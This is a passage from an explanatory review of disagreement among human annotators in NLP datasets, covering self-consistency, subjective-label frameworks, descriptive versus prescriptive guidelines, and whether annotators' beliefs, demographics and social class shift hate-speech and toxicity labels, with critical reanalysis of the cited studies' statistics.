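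Practice can raise agreement within a single project. The Myanmar team gave both annotators in each pair the same 100 posts to label independently each day for four days. Average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. The team used raw agreement after seeing that kappa can be low when hate speech is rare, even if annotators agree on most posts. But raw agreement can hide disagreement about the rare class, since two annotators can reach 93% on mostly harmless posts and still disagree about which ones are hateful.

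The order in which items appear is also part of the setting. An annotator may see a mild insult as harmless after ten violent threats but as toxic after ten compliments. Chew and colleagues list order effects among the influences that models of labelling still need to account for. If everyone sees the items in the same order, the effect may push all the labels in the same direction, so agreement stays high and nobody notices. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator turns the effect into visible disagreement, which tends to average out over many people.

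### Annotators who contradict themselves

Researchers measure an annotator's self-agreement by showing them items they have already labelled and checking whether they give the same answers. Comparing different annotators cannot show this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that language researchers should report self-agreement alongside agreement between annotators, which they seldom do.

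The few available results are discouraging. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) was both researcher and annotator. Shvets divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption", then repeated the whole task twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. Shvets had invented the functions, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the low agreement. The changes also followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the same function tended to begin one step earlier or later than in another round, as if the reader still saw the same story but had moved the turning points. A study of one reader of ancient myths can't tell us much about people who label comments for a living, but it does show that expertise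 does not guarantee consistency.

In a larger study, *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) tested whether annotators' competence changes as they work. They asked 25 people to find 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. The annotators were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, five of each. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then 174 or 175 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

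Average self-agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.44 (0.51 for the experts and 0.39 for the others). Agreement between different people was lower, at 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the last. Because alpha is one minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement, annotators disagreed with each other at about 68% of the chance rate, and with their own labels from a few weeks earlier at about 56% of it. They therefore disagreed with themselves about four-fifths as much as they disagreed with each other.

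Some of this inconsistency may have come from learning. The total number of technique labels hardly changed, but on average only 65% of the labels for a given technique survived into the last round. Annotators often replaced a broad label, such as "liking", with a more specific one. They also became faster, going from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes per dialogue, and felt surer of their answers. The experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, going from 2.3 to 3.3 per dialogue. A language model given 30 labelled dialogues as examples scored slightly higher with the later labels than with the earlier ones, 0.536 compared with 0.521 on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

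Markiewicz and colleagues take these results as signs of growing competence, especially among the experts, but the results are stronger evidence that the annotators changed than that they improved. There were no gold labels to check against, and the language model's score measured how well it matched the labels that the same annotators had given in the middle round. The researchers had also held a session to answer questions after the first round, which alone could make the labels from the middle and last rounds more alike.

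It is therefore hard to decide when to repeat an item as a quality check. Annotators who see it again the next day may remember their answer. After a month of practice, a changed label may mean that they now understand the task better, so a project that removes annotators for contradicting themselves could remove people who have improved.

### Separating a different view from a mistake

Chew and colleagues offer a framework for sorting out these possibilities, based on the way survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. If people watch three hours of television a day, they may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. Each answer is the true value plus an error. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item instead of the person who answers:

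Y_ijt = μ_j + ε_ijt

Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t, μ_j is the item's true value, and ε_ijt is the error. The error has three parts: the difficulty of the item (β_j), the annotator's stable tendencies (ρ_i), and passing circumstances such as tiredness or noise (σ_ijt).

So far, every item has one right answer. For subjective tasks, the framework drops that assumption and gives each annotator a true value of their own:

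μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

Here μ_j is the reading that people share, δ_ij is the amount by which annotator i consistently departs from it, and μ_ij is the answer annotator i believes is right. An annotator now makes an error only when they record something other than what they believe.

Suppose offensiveness runs from 0 to 10 and people label a comment "offensive" if they place it above 5. The shared value of "You're being ridiculous" is 4. One annotator, who hates being talked down to, adds 2 and labels it offensive. Another, who is used to blunt colleagues, subtracts 1 and labels it harmless. They disagree, although neither has made a mistake. If the first annotator then gets tired and clicks "harmless" by accident, the labels match and the error has increased agreement.

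Nobody can observe these values directly, and a single label from each person does not reveal them. If each annotator sees an item only once, a stable personal reading and a momentary slip look identical. Chew and colleagues describe what each source would look like if two annotators labelled a comment twice and later reviewed their own labels. Their examples come down to four patterns:

| Annotator A's labels | Annotator B's labels | Later review | Likely source |
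|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, offensive | Harmless, harmless | Both stand by their labels | Different readings (δ) |
| Offensive, offensive | Harmless, harmless | B rejects both of B's labels | B tends to miss something, such as sarcasm (ρ) |
| Offensive, offensive | Offensive, harmless | B rejects the second label | A slip (σ) |
| Offensive, harmless | Harmless, offensive | Neither can settle on an answer | An ambiguous comment (β) |

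One comment is not enough to establish any of these causes, because an annotator can make the same slip twice and a tendency shows up only over many items. A good design would have the same people label the same large set of items, repeat some of them after a gap, and explain their choices. It would also record each annotator's expertise, time spent on each item, and the circumstances of each session. Few datasets contain all this, partly because a repeated label costs as much as a new one.

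Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a dataset that comes close. Four annotators had labelled 500 items for natural language inference and explained their choices. Two months later, they reviewed each pair of label and explanation, including their own, without knowing who had written it, and judged whether it made sense.

When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. That figure is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. When they counted only the labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, ambiguous items had fewer errors than the others. Annotators who disagreed with everyone else on an ambiguous item usually still thought, two months later, that their reading made sense.

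The researchers conclude that the dataset fits the idea of individual truths better than the idea of a single truth, but their test supports this less clearly than they suggest. They expected individual truths to produce large variance between the people who wrote the labels, and between particular pairs of writer and judge, relative to the variance between items. Instead, the variance was 0.94 between items, 0.02 between writers and 0.23 between pairs. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, and may mean only that some people accept other people's explanations more readily. With four annotators, any of these estimates could change a lot if one person were replaced. A mixture of hard items, personal readings and differences in strictness seems a fairer description. The researchers also accept that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut, such as relying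 on how many words two statements have in common.

### One standard or many

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) makes the best-known case for preserving much of the disagreement between annotators instead of trying to remove it. Plank accepts that some questions have a single answer, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but many questions about language do not. If someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend replies, "I'm just mad at my agent", one annotator could take that as a yes and another as a no. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. The paper cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

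On this view, using a single gold label removes the record that people differed, trains the model to be certain where people are not, and penalises it in testing for answers that many people would accept. Throwing out the disputed items wastes data and can make a model worse. Plank therefore urges researchers to publish each annotator's labels so that others can decide how to use them.

The main difficulty is telling whether disagreement is information or error, which Plank acknowledges is an open problem. The studies of self-agreement make it more pressing. If annotators contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict each other, as they did when they looked for social influence, a 60–40 split among five people may be weak evidence of stable differences of opinion. A model trained to reproduce that split would partly learn how inconsistent the annotators were. This is a good reason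 to collect repeated labels, but the individual labels are still worth keeping because nobody could investigate the question without them.

Even where every view is reasonable, there are also practical reasons to apply a single standard. A website that removes comments needs to treat similar comments alike, and its users need to know the rules. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should choose in advance between descriptive and prescriptive guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators are invited to give their own opinions, as in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they must apply one specified view, even if they disagree with it.

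To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

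| Group | Average raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines clearly made annotators agree more. The control group shows that asking about "criteria" and supplying a definition had no effect by themselves. Its members disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that annotators without detailed rules fall back on their own opinions even when the question sounds objective. Many projects that believe they are applying a standard may instead be collecting annotators' opinions.

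The high kappa shows that people can follow a rulebook, not that the prescriptive labels are a better account of what is hateful. Someone still has to choose the rules, and may leave out the views of the people whom hate speech targets. But written rules at least let outsiders see and criticise that choice, whereas a majority of anonymous annotators gives no reasons. Disagreement also becomes useful in a different way, since it shows developers either that an annotator has misapplied a rule or that the rule needs work. Writing detailed rules can take considerable work, and the guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Even rules that long leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

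To learn from descriptive data what a population thinks of a comment, researchers need dozens or even hundreds of people from that population to label it. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Sap and colleagues that had 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples. Most datasets have a handful of labels per item, too few to describe public opinion.

Plank and Röttger disagree less than they first appear to. Plank's argument is convincing when the goal is to learn how people understand a text, and the advice to keep individual labels is sound for every project. But the argument doesn't justify a company letting each moderator apply a different policy. For a toxic-comment filter, it is probably sensible to collect descriptive labels from the site's users to find out where opinions differ, write a policy that settles those cases, and then train the filter on prescriptive labels. Two sets of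 labels are needed because labels that record what people felt cannot be turned into a consistent policy afterwards.

In practice, developers often don't make this choice. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 23 came with no definition of what the annotators were looking for. They note that small, hand-picked teams suit prescriptive guidelines, because researchers can train them and discuss hard cases with them, while large crowds suit descriptive ones. They also found projects that used the rate of disagreement to measure quality, which makes sense only if all the annotators were supposed to apply the same standard. If researchers asked annotators for their own opinions, a low kappa may simply reflect differences in those opinions.

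## Do annotators' identity and beliefs change the labels they give?

Annotators' beliefs can change the labels they give, most clearly when they judge offensive language. The evidence that gender, age or race also affects labels is weaker than it first appeared, because several analyses treated thousands of ratings from a few people as independent evidence. This matters for building filters because a model trained on annotators' opinions will reproduce the opinions of whoever the developer hired.

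### The early studies

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words but no slurs. The participants then answered questions about their politics and about seven attitudes, such as how harmful they thought hate speech was. One scale, which the researchers called "racist beliefs", measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

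People who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). People one standard deviation above average on the racist beliefs scale rated the posts about one standard deviation less offensive than people one standard deviation below average did. Conservatives also found the posts less offensive than liberals did (−0.37). Demographic gaps were smaller. Women rated the posts about 0.3 standard deviations more offensive than men did, and the gap between Black and white participants was about the same size, with Black participants averaging 3.85 out of 5 and white participants 3.59.

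The effect of annotators' politics depended on the post. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post went to two Black annotators, two white conservatives and two white liberals. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, although in the first study they had been less bothered by the anti-Black posts. The researchers found no difference between Black and white annotators in how harshly they judged African American English, although they had expected white annotators to be harsher.

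These are correlations, and some are unsurprising, since a person who denies that racism is a problem will naturally see less of it in a post. The researchers also asked annotators for their own opinions of the posts, so stricter guidelines might have narrowed the gaps. But the results show that an annotator's beliefs about a subject can be more informative than the annotator's race. Such beliefs may also affect finished filters. On anti-Black posts, Perspective API's scores correlated better with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

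*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people judge comments about their own group differently. The researchers used three pools of raters in the United States: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, giving 382,500 annotations. The researchers picked a third of the comments for mentioning African American people and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

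The pools hardly differed on average. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those of the African American pool, and the second gap could easily have been chance. But on about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. These gaps went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall averages.

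Goyal and colleagues note that 71% of the comments with large gaps between the pools' averages mentioned identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. This seems less striking given that they chose two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the groups. Chance must also explain some of the gaps, because each average came from only five ratings. If the ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two pools drawn from the same population will differ by a point or more on over a tenth of comments. A second control pool would have shown how many large gaps to expect by chance.

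*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset whose annotators matched the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Each person saw 50 comments, for a total of 13,036 ratings. Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian participants did and 0.29 points higher than white participants did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

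### Why each annotator needs a baseline

The regression behind these POPQUORN figures allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some people being stricter than others. Multilevel regression can allow for both. It treats annotator i's rating of comment j as a sum:

y_ij = m + d·g_i + a_i + c_j + e_ij

The average rating in the comparison group is m, and d is the difference between that average and the other group's. The indicator g_i is 1 if the annotator belongs to the other group and 0 if not. The annotator's baseline, a_i, is how much stricter or more lenient they are than the rest of their group. The comment's baseline, c_j, is how much more or less offensive people find it than the average comment, and e_ij is the remainder.

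A model that compares groups of annotators needs a baseline for each comment because annotators usually rate different comments, and a group whose members happened to get the nastiest ones would otherwise look strict. It also needs a baseline for each annotator because all of one person's ratings reflect that person's habits. Suppose a group has 20 members who each rate 50 comments, and three of them rate everything a point higher than other people would. This raises the group's average by 0.15 points. A model without annotator baselines treats the 1,000 ratings as independent and overstates the evidence for a group difference, because the rise comes from only three people and another 20 members might include nobody so strict.

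Suppose two such groups don't really differ. People's baselines have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and their ratings vary around those baselines with a standard deviation of 0.9, after accounting for differences between comments. The gap between the groups' averages then has a standard error of 0.16, so chance alone typically produces a gap of about that size. A model that treats the ratings as independent gives a standard error of only 0.05, and therefore produces a false statistically significant difference more than half the time. Recruiting more people makes the comparison more reliable, but asking each person to rate more comments barely helps.

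Something similar happened with POPQUORN. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reran the original regression and then added a baseline for each annotator. The estimated gap for Black participants barely moved, from 0.183 to 0.187 points, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The 95% confidence interval now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, which is consistent with both no gap and a gap of half a point. The other group differences that had been significant no longer were. Race may well affect these ratings, but 262 people are too few to tell. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about six times as many.

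*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts about the 2024 US election, has the same weakness. Its 34 annotators decided whether each of 1,000 posts contained conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. Ideology was most strongly linked to the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), compared with 0.17 for "hate speech". Annotators further to the right used "hate speech" more often and "speculation" slightly less. However, the tests treated about 3,000 labels as independent, and only six of the annotators were conservative and only three were Republicans, so two or three people with unusual labeling habits could have produced the pattern.

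One such habit is how many labels a person gives. In *P1SCO* (2026), annotators marked the social dimensions they perceived in texts from Reddit, YouTube and Instagram. Men, people under 25 and US nationals tended to attach more labels to each text than other annotators.

### Four datasets reanalysed

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis covered more than 205,000 ratings by over 8,000 annotators. The ratings came from four English-language datasets of offensive or hateful comments: POPQUORN, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, D3CODE and CTDP. The analysis included the annotators' characteristics and features of the texts, such as the number of slurs, people's names and words with negative associations. It also included interactions, which allow the effect of one feature to depend on another, so it could test, for instance, whether a slur raises women's ratings more than men's.

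Each model contained between 455 and 1,652 effects, enough for some to look important by chance. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian method that pulls small and uncertain effects strongly towards zero. They counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value under the model, excluded zero.

No annotator characteristic survived as a main effect, meaning an effect on ratings in general, in either POPQUORN or the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Most of the surviving effects were features of the text (five of seven in POPQUORN and 11 of 15 in Measuring Hate Speech), and the rest were interactions. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, but older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.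 An analysis of age alone would have averaged these opposite patterns together.

Some surviving effects were probably coincidences. Hindu annotators in Measuring Hate Speech seemed to react differently to slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. When the researchers inspected the comments, they found that those with many such features had happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A model trained on the data could learn the same false connection.

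D3CODE is a better test of annotators' characteristics, because it has about 4,300 annotators, from countries that include China, Egypt and the United States, and an average of 32 ratings per comment. The researchers randomly split the annotators into two halves and analysed each separately. Of the characteristics they tested, which included gender, age and country, only the moral value "care" had a main effect in both halves. Care is the importance a person gives to protecting vulnerable people from harm.

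Country mattered in combination with other characteristics, such as age among Egyptian annotators and belief in equality among Chinese ones. About 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between an annotator's characteristics and particular kinds of words. For example, women may have given higher ratings than men to comments with slurs related to prostitution. But only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves of the data, even though the annotators in each half rated the same comments under the same guidelines and had similar backgrounds. A pattern found in one much smaller group of annotators therefore deserves considerable caution.

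CTDP was too large to analyse whole, so the researchers took three samples, about 16% of the data. The only two main effects that held in all three were opinions about the particular comment: whether the annotator was fine with seeing it and whether they thought the website should remove it. Asking whether a website should remove a comment is close to asking how toxic it is, so these results are limited evidence that attitudes matter. The finding about "care" is stronger evidence because D3CODE measured that value separately from any comment.

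Because the method is cautious, it may also miss a real but modest difference between groups, and dividing up a dataset makes this more likely. Strong shrinkage does not fully explain the results, though, because the simpler rerun of the POPQUORN regression used no shrinkage and every previously significant group difference still lost significance. All four datasets concern harmful language in English, and the results may not hold for other tasks or languages.

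### From groups to individuals

Even a real difference between groups may be little help in predicting any one member's labels. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another call a comment toxic. Someone who guesses each person's label from their group will be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

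Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic details help a model predict individual labels. Their model learned from 5,002 people's judgements of toxic comments and had a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. These did not significantly improve predictions, and real groups worked no better than random groups of the same sizes. One likely reason is that a model that already has someone's past labels gains little from knowing their age.

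The follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), covered five tasks, including judgements of politeness and sentiment. A model that received annotators' age, gender, race and education did predict their labels better than a model that saw only the text. But the improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, which let the model identify them individually. The demographic details gave almost no benefit for annotators who were not in the training data.

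Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach a different conclusion, partly from the same toxicity data as the 2023 study. They gave their model a fuller combination of attributes, including race and politics. It scored 0.645 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed toxic comments and false alarms, while a model with a separate component for each annotator scored 0.543. They argue that separate components work badly when each person supplies only about 20 labels, which is a fair criticism of the 2023 design. However, they split their data by text, so many annotators appeared in both the training and test sets, and the model could again have used a detailed combination of attributes to identify individuals. Their result would be much more convincing if it held for new annotators.

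People in the same group also disagree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ people and women have reclaimed and use among themselves to express pride or friendship. Members of each community labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. They agreed little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against LGBTQ people and 0.21 for the one against women. The study had only six to nine annotators per slur and recruited them through networks for people who work in AI, so its results can't be generalised to these communities as a whole. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat one annotator's label as the view of their whole group.

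### How a small effect can decide a label

Researchers also judge the importance of identity by how much of the variance in labels the annotators' characteristics explain. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated this share for ten sets of labels. It ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%, and was 2.9% for offensiveness in POPQUORN. The highest figure came from a dataset that recorded attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Differences between the texts explained far more, up to about 70% of the variance. For comparison, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

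Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, attribute 92% of the variance in sexism labels for English and Spanish tweets to the tweets themselves, and the other 8% to annotators' demographics plus random error. The variances they report show that the 92% also includes differences between annotators. The 8% is almost exactly the amount of random error that this type of model assumes by default, so their calculation gives no separate estimate for demographics.

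Their comparison of two regressions is more useful. In a simple regression, women and people aged 23 to 45 appeared more likely to label a tweet sexist. Once the researchers added baselines for tweets and annotators, the differences by gender and age were no longer significant. Some differences by ethnicity and region remained. Latino annotators were less likely than white annotators to label a tweet sexist, and annotators in Africa were less likely to do so than those in Europe.

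Differences between groups of annotators can explain little of the total variance and still change the labels of particular texts. Suppose that two groups of equal size label 100 comments. Everyone agrees that 45 are toxic and 45 are harmless. For each of the other 10, 80% of group A say "toxic" but only 20% of group B do. Overall, group A uses the label for 53% of comments and group B for 47%, a difference that explains less than 0.5% of the variance. Yet if a developer takes the majority vote of five annotators from group A, each disputed comment has a 94% chance of getting the label "toxic", compared with 6% for five annotators from group B.

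The overall difference can be zero. If group A is stricter on five of the ten disputed comments and group B is stricter by the same amount on the other five, both groups will call 50% of the comments toxic. An analysis of main effects will then find no effect of group membership, although the choice of group still determines the labels of those ten comments. An analysis of interactions between annotators and texts would reveal the pattern, which is why the results from D3CODE matter even though they have replicated inconsistently.

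The groups a developer hires from, then, probably make little difference for most comments. Maurer and colleagues suggest focusing on the texts where they might matter, for example by having many women of different backgrounds label comments that contain slurs against women. This would cost less than recruiting a balanced panel for every comment. But finding out in advance which texts will divide people usually requires a pilot study with many more annotators than the final project will have.

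## Do income, education and social class change the labels?

Researchers don't yet know whether an annotator's social class changes the labels they give. Class could plausibly matter for questions about money or need, but a study that asked richer and poorer annotators such questions had only four annotators in total. Some larger datasets of offensive comments record annotators' income, education or social position, and so far they show little sign of a general effect.

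### How researchers measure class

Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's position by income, education, occupation or wealth. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) describes two ways to measure it. Researchers can ask for facts, usually income, education and occupation, or ask people where they think they stand. For the second method, they generally use the MacArthur scale, a ten-rung ladder with the most privileged people at the top.

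These measures can rank the same person differently. A doctoral student is highly educated but often has a low income, while an electrician who left school at 16 may earn twice as much. A woman who runs the home while her husband works as a surgeon has no income or occupation of her own, and feminist scholars have criticised class scales based on income and occupation partly for this reason. The Great British Class Survey also covered people's savings, whether they owned their home, the status of the people they knew, and their cultural and leisure activities. Its researchers derived seven classes from more than 160,000 responses.

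The right measure of an annotator's class depends on how class would affect their labels. If having been poor makes people more forgiving of theft, researchers need to ask about past hardship, because a well-paid annotator's current income won't reveal it. If the labels depend on understanding a working-class dialect, the place and family an annotator grew up in may be more informative than income or education.

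The American Psychological Association recommends asking about education, income, occupation, and family size and relationships, as well as asking people to place themselves on a social ladder. That takes several questions, and asking about salaries is considered rude in many countries, so most language researchers use a single fact, such as income, as a proxy for class. The ladder is less intrusive and needs only one question, but Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) point out in *The AI Gap*, a survey of chatbot users, that it is biased because most people compare themselves with their peers and conclude that they are somewhere in the middle.

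Comparisons between countries are harder still. An income of $20,000 a year is low in the United States but high in Egypt. Self-placement avoids this problem because people compare themselves with others in their own society, but two people on the seventh rung in different countries may have very different standards of living. Some social divisions don't fit the ladder, such as caste in India, which stays the same when an annotator's income rises. Cercas Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their own definitions of class are mainly Western.

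### How rarely anyone records it

Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-technology papers, to find out how often language researchers consider class. They found 78 papers that used terms such as "social class" or "income", and 20 (their table lists 21) after removing those that mentioned class only in passing. Three of these collected data on socioeconomic status but did not analyse it. Many of the others studied the people who produce language rather than annotators, for example by predicting Twitter users' income from their posts.

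A search of titles and abstracts will miss datasets that record class but don't mention it there, so the count is better evidence of how seldom class is a research topic than of how seldom anyone collects the data. Wang and colleagues read the papers themselves for *Web(er) of Hate*, their survey of 135 hate-speech datasets. For 78 of the datasets, the creators reported nothing about who the annotators were. Age and gender were each available for 33 datasets and education for 18, but only 10 had a proxy for socioeconomic status, such as profession or income. For the great majority of these datasets, nobody can check whether class affected the labels.

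### Four annotators and 1,000 dilemmas

*Born With a Silver Spoon?* (Singh, Keshari and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators from opposite ends of the income scale. The researchers built the SILVERSPOON dataset to test whether language models sympathise with poor people. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 short scenarios in which someone, usually poor, does something questionable out of need and another person objects or reports them. The researchers expanded these to 3,000 by swapping in synonyms, but people labelled only the original 1,000.

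Two annotators had grown up in well-off families and earned more than $200,000 a year. The other two had grown up in poor families and earned less than $40,000. For each scenario, annotators had to decide whether the poor person or the other person was wrong, and could not answer "both" or "neither". When a pair disagreed, the researchers chose one answer at random as the pair's label.

Cohen's kappa was 0.781 for the richer pair, 0.793 for the poorer pair, and 0.141 between the classes. These figures imply that the members of each pair gave the same answer to about 90% of the scenarios. The labels of the two pairs matched for only about 58%, compared with the 51% expected by chance.

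The richer pair sided with the poor person in 46.67% of cases, compared with 36.30% for the poorer pair. This does not fit a view that Singh and colleagues describe as common on social media, that richer people don't understand the difficulties of poorer ones. Neither pair was always the more lenient. The published figures imply that only the richer pair sided with the poor person in about 26% of cases, and only the poorer pair did in about 16%. When a mother with little money stole nutritional supplements for her malnourished child, the richer pair blamed the mother and the poorer pair blamed the pharmacist who caught her. When a farm worker illegally drew water from a public well at night, the richer pair blamed the villager who reported him and the poorer pair blamed the farm worker.

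The study shows that a model's score can depend on whose labels serve as the standard. GPT-4 matched 65% of the poorer pair's labels but 58% of the richer pair's. It was also much harsher than either pair, siding with the poor person in only 157 of 3,000 cases, though this version of the model is now several years old.

But the study can't show that class caused the difference between the pairs. If the four annotators fell into two like-minded pairs for some other reason, such as religion, there would be a one-in-three chance that those pairs matched the rich and poor ones, because four people can form two pairs in only three ways. Having them label more scenarios wouldn't change this probability.

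The close agreement within each pair is a reason for caution. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, only the group with detailed guidelines agreed this closely. Singh and colleagues gave their annotators one line of instructions, which did not explain whether "wrong" meant illegal or immoral. Two people who reach a kappa of nearly 0.8 on moral dilemmas with so little guidance probably have more in common than their income. They may have understood the question in the same way, or share a political outlook.

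Singh and colleagues present the dataset as a starting point and say that more annotators would give a clearer picture. They acknowledge that political beliefs may affect the answers. They also note that even their poorer annotators had internet access, so the dataset leaves out some of the poorest people.

### How many annotators a comparison needs

A simple calculation shows why two people per class are too few. As in the earlier example of two groups of annotators, suppose that people's baselines have a standard deviation of 0.5 points (s_a) and that their ratings vary around those baselines with a standard deviation of 0.9 points (s_e). If n people from each class rate m comments each, the standard error of the difference between the classes is:

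SE = √[(2/n) × (s_a² + s_e²/m)]

The number of comments, m, appears only in the last term. With two people per class, the standard error is 0.52 points at 40 comments each and 0.50 at 1,000. Adding more comments cannot lower it further, because they only measure the same four people more precisely. With 200 people per class, the standard error falls to about 0.05.

The table applies to studies in which everyone rates many comments. The last column gives the smallest true gap that a study would detect at least 80% of the time, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

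| People per class | Standard error (points) | Smallest gap reliably detected (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | well over 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.16 | about 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The gaps by race and age that Pei and Jurgens first reported for POPQUORN were about 0.2 to 0.3 points. If class gaps are of a similar size, a study needs roughly 50 to 100 people per class, and more if it also has to separate the effect of class from those of correlated traits such as age, race and region. The people must also be reasonably typical of their class. A sample of two hundred poor students from one university would give a small standard error but reveal little about poor people in general.

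### Larger datasets

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has enough annotators for a proper comparison. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed its 135,556 labels, which annotators on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Each annotator labelled about 17 posts as hate speech, not hate speech or "maybe", and 7,906 of them reported their income:

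| Annual income | Annotators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 375 | 4.7% |
| $10,000–50,000 | 3,321 | 42.0% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 3,079 | 38.9% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 1,009 | 12.8% |
| Over $200,000 | 122 | 1.5% |

Giorgi and colleagues took one characteristic at a time, such as having a PhD, and compared the labels from people who had it with other people's labels for the same posts. They measured how often the two labels differed (prevalence) and how one-sided those differences were (intensity). Prevalence is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ. Intensity ranges from −1, if the group always gave the less hateful of the two differing labels, to +1, if it always gave the more hateful one. For example, labels from PhD holders and other people might differ in 300 of 1,000 comparisons, with the PhD holder giving the less hateful label in 180 of these and the more hateful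 one in 120. The prevalence would then be 0.3 and the intensity would be (120 − 180) / 300, or −0.2.

The researchers found that people whose education ended with high school tended to see more hate than other annotators, and people with PhDs tended to see less. They described similar patterns for age, gender, religion and sexuality but drew no general conclusion about income.

The education result is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Only 89 annotators had a PhD, and the significance tests compared labels without adjusting for each annotator's baseline, so a few unusually lenient people could have had a large influence. The tests found a significant difference in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target group, so many that some probably reflect individual habits. The analysis also looked at one characteristic at a time, which leaves other explanations open.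 Atheists and younger annotators also saw less hate, and if PhD holders were less religious than other annotators, religion may explain the apparent effect of education.

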